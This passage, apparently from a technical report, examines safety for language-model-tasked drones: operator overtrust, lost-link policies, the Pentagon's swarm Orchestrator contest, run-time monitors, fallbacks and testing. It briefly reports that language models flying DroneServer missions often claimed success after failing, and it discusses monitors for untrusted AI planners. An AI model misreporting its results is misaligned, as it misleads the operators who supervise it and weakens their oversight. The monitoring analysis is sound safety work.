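More recent experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to Patriot. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), volunteers had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly displayed pictures during a simulated drone mission. A robot then gave a random answer. When it disagreed with them, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were not professional drone operators, and the pictures were hard to remember, so relying on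 a second opinion was somewhat reasonable. Trained crews might do better, though training made the Patriot crew more trusting.

Language models' fluent explanations can also mislead the person supervising the drone. The models that flew DroneServer's missions often reported success after a failure, so a progress display should take its information from the autopilot rather than the model.

The order in which information appears probably matters too. In a fictional scene from Strachan's *Team Players*, an officer sensibly identifies an underwater intruder from its silhouette before asking the software, which reports a 98% match. Someone who saw the 98% first may have trouble forming an independent opinion.

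An employer can measure how much an operator over-trusts the drone by planting errors among the requests the operator reviews. Suppose an operator handles 300 real requests in a month, three of them wrong. The trainer adds 15 deliberately wrong requests and blocks the drone from acting on them. If the operator approves six of the 15, the miss rate is 40%, and at that rate an average of 1.2 of the three real errors would also be approved. This is better evidence about safety than a statement that a person approved every action, although 15 is a small sample and the planted errors have to resemble real ones.

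### When jamming removes the supervisor

Jamming makes onboard autonomy attractive, but it also cuts the supervisor's link to the drone. NSIN (2025), a US defence innovation office, describes small teams that find and attack targets while their connections to headquarters and neighbouring units are "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited". It says current systems depend too much on bandwidth. The Lava regiment likewise hopes its vehicles will rely less on a continuous link such as Starlink satellite internet.

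When the radio link is lost, a drone that needs human approval can't proceed, but a supervised drone carries on and nobody can stop it. Jamming can therefore leave a supervised drone acting without human control, even though nobody decided that it should. Somebody has to decide before take-off what the drone may do if it loses the link.

| Response to a lost link | Where it works best | Main weakness |
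|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Mapping a cave or empty land | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Let authority expire after a set time | Tasks in which the facts change at a known pace | Somebody has to choose the time, and an old approval can still be wrong before it expires |
| Narrow the permissions | Missions that mix harmless and dangerous steps | The software has to notice the loss promptly |
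| Return or land | Most civil flights | Anyone with a jammer can end the mission |

An expiry time should depend on how fast the approved situation can change. If a person has checked that there is nobody within 30 metres of a drop point, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could reach it in about 21 seconds. With a clear radius of 10 metres, they could reach it in 7. In general,

longest safe delay = clear distance ÷ fastest likely speed

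Permission to photograph a wood can last for the whole flight, but permission to drop something there may have to expire within seconds. A time limit short enough to make the drop safe would be too short for the photography, so the two permissions need separate limits. The drone must not be able to renew its own permissions, and its clock must keep running when it loses satellite signals.

It is safer if losing the radio link can reduce what a drone is allowed to do but never increase it. A disconnected search drone, for example, could keep searching its approved area but lose permission to descend near people or release anything. Narrowing permissions in this way works well alongside approvals that expire. Military commanders may object that jamming would then prevent every attack, but if drones gained freedom when they lost contact, enemy jamming or a broken antenna could leave them with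 more freedom and nobody in charge.

Automatically returning home or landing after losing the radio link suits most civil flights, because cancelling an inspection harms nobody. Neither response is always safe. For example, the route home may cross the storm that broke the link.

Operators can also try to keep the radio link working. The Ukrainian defence ministry says its drones can stay on course under jamming because their communications are protected, and the group-control system works without satellite positioning. The system also lets operators fly by hand in the final stage. This is a sensible safeguard, but it needs a good connection near the destination, where jamming may be strongest.

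When the radio link is intermittent, an operator who presses "stop" may assume that the drone has stopped even though the command never arrived. The screen should show whether each command has been sent, acknowledged by the drone or carried out. It should also show how old the drone's last reported position is. If the drone flies at 20 m/s and last reported 90 seconds ago, it could be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres of that position. The screen should draw a circle of that radius, because an icon at the last reported position would mislead the operator.

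### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one person command many uncrewed vehicles in ordinary language. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to DIU (2026), the software should translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by the machines.

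The main aim of the Pentagon's drone swarm challenge is to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that commanders can't spare a soldier to operate each one. Entrants supply only software. NextGen Defense reports that it must work with existing vehicles, stay within limits the operator sets and run without access to remote computers.

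Companies had until 25 January to apply for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being told. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months. A company that fails one phase can't enter the next, and nobody can join late. The contest starts with software alone and moves on to real vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the later stages call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official said in the announcement that the software would directly affect the systems' lethality, so the contest concerns attacks as well as transport and reconnaissance.

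Some of the sample orders are much harder to translate than others. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed boat) needs little interpretation once the software has the boats' positions. Another order tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software needs a definition of a threat, and the order doesn't specify whether the vehicles may report, follow or attack one that crosses the line. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions, and argues that any delegated authority should be explicit, limited and reversible. A carefully designed orchestrator would request clarification of what the order permits before accepting it.

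The organisers want operators to understand the drones as well as command them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes guidance for entrants that requires realistic displays of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is an excellent requirement, because an operator who presses "stop" while the connection is jammed could otherwise assume that the drones had received the command.

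The requirement that the operator constantly understand what the vehicles are doing is hard to reconcile with the requirement that they keep working when the connection is intermittent, because the operator then can't always know what they are doing. An accurate display can show that the operator has lost control, but it can't restore that control. In practice, constant understanding therefore has to mean that the operator knows in advance what a disconnected vehicle may do.

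The contest's published criteria include little about how anyone will check this understanding. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and connects different kinds of vehicle. Workload is a poor measure of understanding, because an operator who approves everything without looking has very little to do. Evaluators could test understanding better by pausing an exercise without warning, blanking the screens and asking the operator what each vehicle is doing, why, and whether it is still in contact. Human-factors researchers have long used this method with pilots. The evaluators may be doing something like it, but it isn't in the public descriptions.

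An experiment from the same month shows how unclear a person's role can be, even in a short demonstration. In a Pentagon video of four drones striking three simulated tanks, the narrator says that the leading drone "will identify what needs to be hit", which a viewer would take to mean that the drone chose the targets. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements could be true if the drone only located targets that the operator had already marked.

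### OpenAI, xAI and Google

OpenAI didn't submit its own bid, but according to the Los Angeles Times, its technology appears in at least two of the successful ones. One came from a team led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI's software would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not fly the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. One of them said OpenAI would provide an openly available model, not its most advanced ones. A company spokesperson described the involvement as cursory.

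Some defence officials want the same boundary for all generative AI in the contest, with models translating commands but not controlling the drones' behaviour. The limit is useful because a model that can't issue flight commands can do less damage. But translating a command involves choosing what it means, so a model that turns "a threat" into "any boat" has made a kind of targeting decision, even if other software picks the boat. A document from the bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, where a misreading would affect every later step. The limit works only if the operator approves the translated order as well as the spoken one.

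SpaceX and xAI, both Elon Musk's companies, are reportedly working on the whole project, including the parts that OpenAI avoids. This claim relies on Bloomberg's sources, since neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published a detailed division of work. The Decoder notes that Musk signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

Google advanced in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest and then withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company notified the government of its decision on 11 February, after an internal ethics review. Its official reason was a lack of resources. CNews' *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the records containing this reason date from after the withdrawal, and that some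 employees who had worked on the project were disappointed. A Google spokesperson said the company preferred projects where its models were most effective, and didn't answer a question about the ethics review.

The ethics review may have been the real reason, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The petition from more than 600 employees can't have been the cause, because they sent it in late April, over two months later. Google also didn't give up military work in general. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that it has since agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI models for any "lawful governmental purpose". According to CNews, Palantir also took part in the contest, and Anthropic applied unsuccessfully.

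The contest was still unfinished in November 2026, well past its planned six months. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) carried a Pentagon statement on 20 November that the programme had "advanced". ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon will publish results when the contest ends. Until then, outsiders can't compare the entrants' error rates or see how many vehicles one person managed.

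### A Russian system that waits for confirmation

Russian developers showed a similar product at a drone congress in St Petersburg in October 2026. According to CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026), the operator speaks or types a task for a group of ground or air vehicles. The software checks whether they can do it, divides the mission among them and waits for manual confirmation. The operator can then follow their progress, end the mission or give them new targets. CNews doesn't name the developer, a company that belongs to the Russian research and production centre Ushkuynik.

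This arrangement appears cautious and resembles the approvals in NELV. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, the operator confirms the start of the mission. Neither account states whether the vehicles also wait for confirmation when the software changes the plan or chooses a target, or what they do if they lose their link after the initial confirmation. If they need only that confirmation, the operator just supervises the rest of the mission, and jamming could end that supervision.

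The developers' claims come through the state news agency TASS, with no published tests. The news site Life.ru notes that they haven't said how many vehicles one person can control or when the system will enter use. The number of vehicles matters for safety because an operator can realistically spend 30 seconds on each confirmation when controlling three vehicles, but with thirty the confirmation would probably become a formality.

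## Detecting and handling failures in flight

An operator supervising several drones can't catch a fault that develops in two seconds or respond to one that develops while the radio link is down, so software on the aircraft has to handle these faults. Checking a plan before take-off removes some bad commands, but it can't prevent a gust, a sensor failure or a planner that stops responding. The aircraft therefore also needs a run-time monitor.

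### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, dates the basic design, called the Simplex architecture, to 1998 and its first use on aircraft, by Lui Sha, to 2001. Two controllers run side by side, which Sha described as using "simplicity to control complexity". The complicated controller normally flies the aircraft because it performs better, but nobody can prove it safe. The other is simple enough for engineers to verify.

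Airliners already use this idea. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller tuned for performance and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

ASTM International, an American standards organisation, turned the design into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers any component that lacks the usual evidence of aviation safety, which would include a language model. On the drone looking for the red jacket, it would work like this:

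1. The planner proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 m/s.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares readings that ought to agree.
3. A safety monitor works out whether the aircraft is about to break a limit.
4. If it is, a switch blocks the planner's commands and passes on those of a recovery function, which is the trusted controller.
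5. The recovery function brakes, climbs or turns. Once the aircraft is back in its normal range, the monitor may return control to the planner.

A person can be the recovery function, as the safety pilot was in the MQ-72C's test flights, or the untrusted component that needs monitoring. ASTM's example of the latter is the pilot of an aircraft with a system that stops it from hitting the ground, like those fitted to US Air Force F-16s, because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

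The standard uses an outer line that the aircraft must never cross and an inner trigger line at which the recovery function takes over. If the recovery function can't bring the aircraft back inside the trigger line, it may keep control and fly the aircraft safely between the two lines. If the aircraft crosses the outer line, the arrangement has failed.

It also has to work wherever the drone flies. ASTM defines the usable region as

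usable region = (states in which a monitor detects the fault) ∩ (states in which a recovery function works)

where ∩ means the overlap. A recovery function that climbs away from obstacles doesn't work under a bridge, and a monitor that relies on a camera doesn't work in fog. The drone should stay out of both places, or its designers should add a monitor or a recovery function that can cope there.

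Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, add that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the level of assurance that the planner's job would normally require, which is high if a mistake could kill someone. The designer no longer has to prove that the planner itself meets that level, or repeat the proof after every update.

### When to switch

A monitor has to check continually whether the trusted controller could still rescue the drone if it took over immediately, because waiting until the drone reaches the fence is too late.

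Let h be the distance from the aircraft to the nearest limit, counted as negative beyond it. Let b(t) be the state (position, speed, heading and so on) that the aircraft would be in t seconds from now if the trusted controller took over immediately. The planner may keep control only while

h(b(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and b(T) is in B

B is a set of states that the trusted controller can maintain, such as hovering inside the geofence, and T is the time it has to reach one of them. A drone 30 metres inside the fence meets this condition if it is hovering, but fails it if it is flying towards the fence at 20 m/s. The monitor has to test the worst state the planner could reach before the next check, because once the condition fails, the trusted controller can no longer keep the drone inside the fence. The drone can also hover only as long as its battery lasts, so the energy needed to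 get home is a separate limit.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a condition of this form on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Their software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. The backup's weight rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and position, even when the pilot on board tried to break them.

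This is good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft whose engineers know exactly how it behaves. In the tests, the software supervised a human pilot, but it could supervise an AI system in the same way. A cheap drone is harder to predict. If it carries a heavier camera than usual or has a chipped propeller, it may brake less sharply than the model predicts, and b(t) will be wrong.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove before a flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that thoroughly verifies the monitor and the backup controller beforehand, and another that doesn't require a verified backup. In the second approach, the software checks each backup path as it computes it and keeps the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves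 that this can be safe and applies it to simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. SANDO's rule of falling back on its previous path is similar. The checks still need a correct model of the aircraft and of everything it might hit.

### A geofence at 20 m/s

For a multirotor flying straight at a geofence, the condition reduces to a stopping distance:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

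Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², and needs 0.5 seconds to read its sensors, decide and start braking. It travels 10 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking, so the monitor must take over at least 60 metres from the fence. At 10 m/s, 17.5 metres would be enough.

Those 60 metres assume still air and a perfectly known position. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the braking distance rises to 67 metres. A position error of 5 metres adds another 5. A monitor that checks five times a second may notice the problem 0.2 seconds late, which adds 4 metres. Together, these raise the distance the drone needs from 60 metres to about 86.

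A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. At 20 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, it needs about 71 metres to turn parallel to the fence. It also travels 10 metres during the delay and some further distance while rolling into the turn. In the corner of a fenced area, turning away from one side may take it through another, so the monitor has to predict the whole manoeuvre.

Designers could trigger the recovery much earlier, but that would cause more false alarms. A monitor that checks five times a second makes 18,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the drone will abandon its task nearly twice an hour, and its operator may be tempted to switch the monitor off. Waiting for three bad results in a row removes most random errors, but it delays the recovery by 0.4 seconds, in which the drone travels 8 metres at this speed.

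The drone can also get stuck at the trigger line if the planner keeps steering it towards the fence and the monitor keeps pulling it back. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. One way is to return control to the planner only when the drone is well inside the line and the planner has produced a different plan.

### Fallbacks and when they are dangerous

The geofence is a simple case because braking is nearly always safe. Other failures need other fallbacks, and each fallback can make the situation worse if the drone uses it in the wrong place.

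| Failure | How the software detects it | Usual fallback | When the fallback is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | No valid message from the operator for a set number of seconds | Drop risky permissions, then return by a route checked beforehand | Several drones lose the link together and return through the same airspace |
| Lost satellite positioning | Too few satellites, or a position that disagrees with the cameras and motion sensors | Hold position by camera, then land | Over water or in the dark the camera has nothing to fix on; in a 5 m/s wind the drone may drift up to 300 metres in a minute |
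| Low battery | The energy left approaches the amount needed to get home, plus the reserve | Return, or divert to a nearer landing place | A headwind has made home unreachable, or the nearest flat ground is a road |
| Sensor fault | Two sensors disagree, or a reading jumps faster than the aircraft can move | Ignore the faulty sensor, slow down and land | Two of three sensors share a fault, such as ice, and outvote the one that works |
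| Planner stalled or contradicting itself | No new command before a deadline, or successive plans that point in different directions | Hold, then fly a simple scripted route home | A winged drone can't hover, and a multirotor may be hovering above people |
| Target no longer identifiable | The match score stays low, or two candidates score almost the same | Stop following, keep a distance and ask the operator; cancel any release or attack | Circling to look again brings the drone low over bystanders, or it resumes with a similar person |

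Failures can also happen together. If a jammer blocks both the radio link and satellite positioning, the drone can't respond to the lost link in the usual way, by flying home, without a position fix. ASTM therefore requires a priority order when there are several recovery functions, and counts a function as available only if it is working and suits the situation. The order has to be set before take-off. A small multirotor might sensibly return home if it has a position fix and enough energy, land at a prepared site if that is all it can reach, and otherwise descend slowly on the spot.

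A stalled planner is hard to recognise because a large model can take seconds to produce a plan even when nothing is wrong. Lee (2026) calculates in *Aero-VPA* that a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, producing its output one number at a time on a small drone computer, would take at least 5.6 seconds to plan 16 steps. At 5 m/s, the drone flies 28 metres in that time. A monitor with a one-second deadline would raise constant false alarms, while a six-second deadline would let the drone fly 30 metres before the monitor detected a failed planner. A designer can avoid this trade-off by giving every plan an expiry time and leaving collision avoidance to faster software.

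Software can detect when a planner contradicts itself by comparing the overlapping parts of successive plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes STAC, a statistical monitor for robot arms that does this and requires almost no computation. A sudden change of plan isn't always a fault, because a person may have stepped into the drone's path. The comparison also won't catch a planner that is consistently wrong.

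Large models can help with fallbacks if they run before an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system in which models that handle both images and text work slowly in the background during normal flight, identifying possible landing places and anticipating failures. When a monitor raises an alarm, faster software plans a path to one of those places. This lets a quadcopter choose a safe roof and avoid a burning building, which a fixed "land now" rule could not do. But if a model mistakes a glass roof for a solid one, the fallback is unsafe too, so the drone should still have a simple fallback in reserve.

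### Flight termination

If the recovery function also fails, flight termination deliberately ends the flight by cutting the motors or opening a parachute. Nagarajan and colleagues describe its use in ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones. If the drone violates its geofence, the monitor terminates the flight to keep the drone from flying over a populated area. This is acceptable because the route crosses empty land. Cutting the motors over a crowded square could cause the accident the system is meant to prevent.

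A drone keeps moving after its flight is terminated. If the motors cut out at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, the drone falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands some 90 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres. So to keep the drone off a road, the termination line should be at least 100 metres from the road, and the braking line another 60 metres back. A parachute softens the landing but may carry the drone further. At a descent rate of 5 m/s, the drone takes 20 seconds to come down from the same height, and a 10 m/s wind can carry it 200 metres in that time.

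The termination system must not rely on the planner, because the fault that sends the drone through the geofence may be in the planner. A stalled planner can't trigger termination, and a mistaken one may report success after a failure, as DroneServer's models often did. The planner should have no command that delays or disables termination.

Ideally the system is independent of the autopilot as well, with its own processor, battery, radio receiver and source of position. If everything on board uses the same satellite receiver and it is wrong by 200 metres, the planner, the autopilot and the geofence could all place the drone inside the permitted area when it is outside.

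Designers also have to decide what the termination system does when it loses its own radio signal. If it cuts the motors, a loose antenna will bring down a healthy drone, but if it does nothing, a jammer can remove the operator's last means of stopping the aircraft. Cutting the motors is probably better over empty land. Over a town, a designer might let the system act on its own measurement of position and height, so that it doesn't need the signal.

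### Lockheed Martin's fuel test

Many failures develop slowly enough for a person to choose the response. Lockheed Martin (2025) describes a live demonstration with two drones, a Stalker XE and an Alta X, in which the team simulated several kinds of fuel problem on the Stalker. Within seconds, software drew up new plans and displayed them to the operator, who could discuss them with a chat assistant. After the operator picked one, the software gave the Stalker's remaining tasks to the Alta X and ordered the Stalker back to base.

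This division of work is good because software can quickly list which aircraft could take over which task, and the operator may have information the software lacks, such as that one of the tasks no longer matters. The drone in trouble goes home without anyone having to abandon the mission.

DroneXL, a trade news site, writes that "onboard AI" reassigned the tasks, but Lockheed Martin says the software is in the ground control system. The difference matters because if the Stalker had lost its radio link as well as its fuel, the ground software could not have sent it any commands, and the aircraft would have needed its own rule for turning back.

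Lockheed Martin doesn't report the number of trials, the rate of missed or false alarms, or how the software confirmed that the Alta X had the range and sensors for its new tasks. A handover can spread a problem if the second drone accepts work it can't finish, or if the same headwind has left both drones short of energy. The software should run the second drone's plan through all the checks it would use for any new mission.

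### Results with learned planners

Uysal and colleagues point out that vision-language-action models are hard to audit against explicit limits because the network generates actions directly rather than choosing them from a list, so the monitor has to watch the drone's movements.

Lee tested this on a neural network that flies a simulated quadcopter through forests. The network takes camera images and a position to reach instead of language instructions, but nobody can verify it, just as nobody can verify the planner in a language-tasked drone. A "shield" between the network and the autopilot keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds after the camera last detected them, adjusts any velocity that would lead to a collision, and holds the drone still if the network stops sending output. If the drone gets too close to an obstacle, the shield flies it back the way it came.

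| Outcome of 180 simulated missions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The few remaining missions ended in other ways. Five other versions of the network improved by similar amounts. In some missions, the drone stopped making progress instead of crashing, which is a large improvement as long as it has enough battery to get home. More than a fifth of the missions still ended in a crash, at average speeds under 1.4 m/s. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a good planner, and a network that crashes on 72% of its flights without a shield needs to be improved as well as shielded.

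In a pilot test of Lee's first shield, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. The camera covered only 73 degrees, and when the shield moved the drone sideways or backwards to escape one tree, the drone often hit another. Lee added the memory of past obstacles in response. Even a simple recovery function can be wrong, so it should be called "trusted" only after someone has tested it.

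Sanyal and Roy (2024), in *ASMA*, tested a simulated drone on instructions such as "Find the mailbox, and fly towards it." The drone matches each landmark in the instruction to an object in the camera image, and a safety filter keeps it about 2 metres from obstacles, including moving people and birds. Across eight instructions, success rates ranged from 49% to 61% without the filter and from 93% to 96% with the better of its two versions.

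The improvement is probably real, but the exact figures are hard to reconcile. Success meant finishing within 1 metre of the target. For one short instruction, 95% of the trials succeeded, yet the average final error was 2.4 metres. To produce that average, the failed trials would have had to end about 30 metres from the target on average, although the whole flight was only about 8 metres long. The filter also ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and Sanyal and Roy say it needs further optimisation before it can run on a drone's own computer.

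*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to a language model's decisions in simulated pursuits and describes the result as provably safe. Such a proof covers only the limits written as equations, which don't include a rule against chasing the wrong aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke mention monitors, tested by other researchers on real quadcopters, that check for unusual patterns in a language model's internal representation of a scene and trigger a fallback.

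### A safe flight to the wrong car

Like the constraint checker and SANDO, the run-time monitors described so far can't detect that a drone has chosen the wrong target. If the drone picks the wrong car and hovers over a stranger while staying inside the geofence, every monitor will report a normal flight because the drone isn't at risk of breaking any physical limit.

In *ASMA*, a drone in a simulated city matched 92% of landmarks to the right object. The filter could not correct the other 8%, but it could keep the drone from hitting anything on the way to them. When no object scored high enough, the software flagged the landmark as unresolved, which is much better than guessing, but this check does not catch a wrong match with a high score.

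*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model checks its own decision, the check can have the same blind spots that produced the decision. Using a separate model is better, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

A second model that checks the first model's choices of target catches fewer errors when the same pictures mislead both. For example, the first model might make 1,000 choices, 50 of them wrong, and the second might catch 90% of the errors it has a fair chance of noticing. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 5 wrong choices get through. If half of the errors come from pictures that mislead both models, all 25 of those get through, along with 2 or 3 others, so the check catches fewer than half of the errors. If the second model also rejects 5% of the correct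 choices, it raises about 48 false alarms to catch 22 or 23 errors.

The two models are likely to make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar pictures from the internet, and almost certain to if they are given the same blurred frame. Buying the second model from a different company doesn't solve this. A developer can measure the problem by collecting the first model's mistakes and counting how many the second one catches. The second model's overall accuracy may be high even if it catches few of them, because most cases are easy.

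Checks on meaning are slow, too. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also tried commercial vision-language models as monitors, and found that querying them can take a long time. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels 60 metres while it waits three seconds for an answer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. Designers should therefore use fast, simple monitors for obstacles and save the slower check for moments when the drone can wait, such as before it descends towards a person or releases a load.

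### Checking a decision against other evidence

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues check a language model with software that contains no language model. In their system, a search drone photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses on a rock. A language model judges whether the clue belongs to the missing person and proposes an area to search next. Separate software then estimates how likely the person is to be in each area:

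likelihood of an area = (how easily they could have walked there by now) × (how strongly people tend to follow its features, such as trails or shorelines)

It ranks the areas after allowing for their size, and compares the proposed one with the best:

ratio = score of the proposed area ÷ score of the best area

If both the rank and the ratio are high, the drone goes ahead. If they fall short but either one meets a weaker threshold, a human reviews the proposal. Otherwise, the software rejects it. The thresholds are looser when the software's estimate of the missing person's location is very uncertain. A further check covers the time and battery power the search would use.

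The researchers tried this on ten invented or partly invented searches, five of which started from reports of real ones.

| Where the clue was | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from where the person was last seen | 26% | 30% | 44% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The check clearly responds to implausible plans. The test had no true location for the missing person, so it is unknown whether the check rejected the right plans. It also sent so many ordinary proposals for human review that an operator with several drones might start approving them without looking.

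These results come from the version in which the check ignores the clue. This is a drawback because a search team would want to follow a real clue far from the expected area. In another version, the software raises the likelihood of areas near the clue before it checks the plan, and it approved more plans of both kinds. But this version relies on the language model to classify the clue as relevant or irrelevant. If the model wrongly attributes a stranger's glove to the missing child, the likelihood map shifts towards the glove, and the check then approves the mistaken search. The language model accepted no irrelevant clues in ten tests, but ten easy cases (one was an old boot in a search for a three-year-old) can't rule the problem out.

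To check that the drone has found the person in the red jacket, a designer could use evidence that the first model did not have, such as a second view from another angle, a thermal camera, or a map on which the user has marked the car. Distance is a particularly good check because conventional software can calculate it without a model interpreting anything. If the user marked a car at the north end of the car park and the drone is descending towards one at the south end, the drone should stop, keep its height and ask the user. If the link is down, it should record what it saw and leave without going closer.

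## Testing the system before it flies near people

Before the drone flies over a real car park, engineers have to test the check that confirms it has reached the right car. They divide this work into verification, which means testing whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which means testing whether the specification is the right one.

Suppose the specification for finding a missing person requires the drone to hover near the first person in a red jacket it finds beside a parked car. Engineers could verify this in an afternoon with a car and a volunteer. But if the missing person's brother is also wearing a red jacket and is waiting by his car, the drone will hover near him and still meet its specification. Only validation, such as having a rescue team use the drone in a realistic exercise, can reveal this kind of fault.

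DO-178, the main standard for conventional aviation software, requires developers to trace every requirement through to the code and the tests. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a preprint on certifying AI, investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified this way. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are consistent with that claim only if "failure" means that the software didn't follow its specification. The flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification let one faulty sensor cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

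Tests can have the wrong specification too, as DroneServer's did when they passed hovering flights without scoring the duration.

### Why nobody can test every instruction

An altitude command is easy to test. If the limit is 40 metres, an engineer can try 39, 40 and 41 and reasonably assume that 25 will work like 24. Instructions in ordinary language are harder to test because a drone that correctly handles "Search the car park, then the playground" may get "Search the car park, not the playground" badly wrong, even though only one word has changed.

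Even a narrow form of request has many versions. Ten verbs, 20 kinds of object, 10 colours, 10 relations such as "behind" and 20 landmarks can be combined into 400,000 sentences. Simulating each for six minutes in 10 kinds of weather would take one computer about 46 years. A thousand computers could finish in under three weeks, but a user could still say something that isn't on the list. A language model can also give different answers to the same sentence, so one trial of each wouldn't be enough.

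The designers of the T-33's language interface avoided this problem in 2004 by using a vocabulary small enough to check completely. With a language model, testers have to sample commands instead. They should collect these from the people who will use the drone, because the navigator that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse with ordinary people's wording.

The model may also do more than anyone asked, so testers should look for extra actions as well as missing ones.

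### From written limits to public flights

The first step is to write down the operating conditions, because every later result applies only to them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, identify three definitions as central. The concept of operations describes who will use the system and what for. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole aircraft may fly. The operational design domain covers the conditions in which a learned component, such as the person detector, has to work. An aircraft may fly well at dusk when its detector can no longer tell red from brown. The developers then have to improve the detector, or the operator has to give up flying at dusk.

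The tests then usually go from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | The detector misses jackets in shade; the language model misreads "behind the car" | Faults that arise only when the parts work together |
| Simulation with varied wording and weather | Plans that fail when the user rephrases the request or the wind rises | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as glare on a wet road |
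| Hardware in the loop | Slow answers, lost messages and overheating on the drone's own computers | Real vibration, light and airflow |
| Flights over an empty range | Real braking distances, position errors and gaps in radio coverage | How strangers react; rare faults |
| Wider use, starting at closed sites with trained staff | Requests that nobody imagined; operators' bad habits | Faults too rare to have happened yet |

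In simulation, testers should vary several things at once, since a drone may cope with odd wording or strong wind alone but fail when they occur together. Ten wordings, five wind speeds, five scenes and four kinds of light make 1,000 combinations, but fifty well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, such as the third wording with the strongest wind. These runs can reveal faults that need two conditions to occur together, though they can miss those that need three.

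In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the drone's real computers sit on a bench and receive artificial sensor signals from a simulator. The test should last as long as the mission, because a computer that responds promptly may slow down after twenty minutes when it gets hot.

When a late stage of testing reveals a fault, developers should add a case for it to the earlier tests. For example, if a drone on the range misidentifies a red fire extinguisher as a jacket, they should add extinguishers to the detector's test pictures and to the simulator.

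### What a run of clean flights shows

If a system fails on a share p of its flights, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

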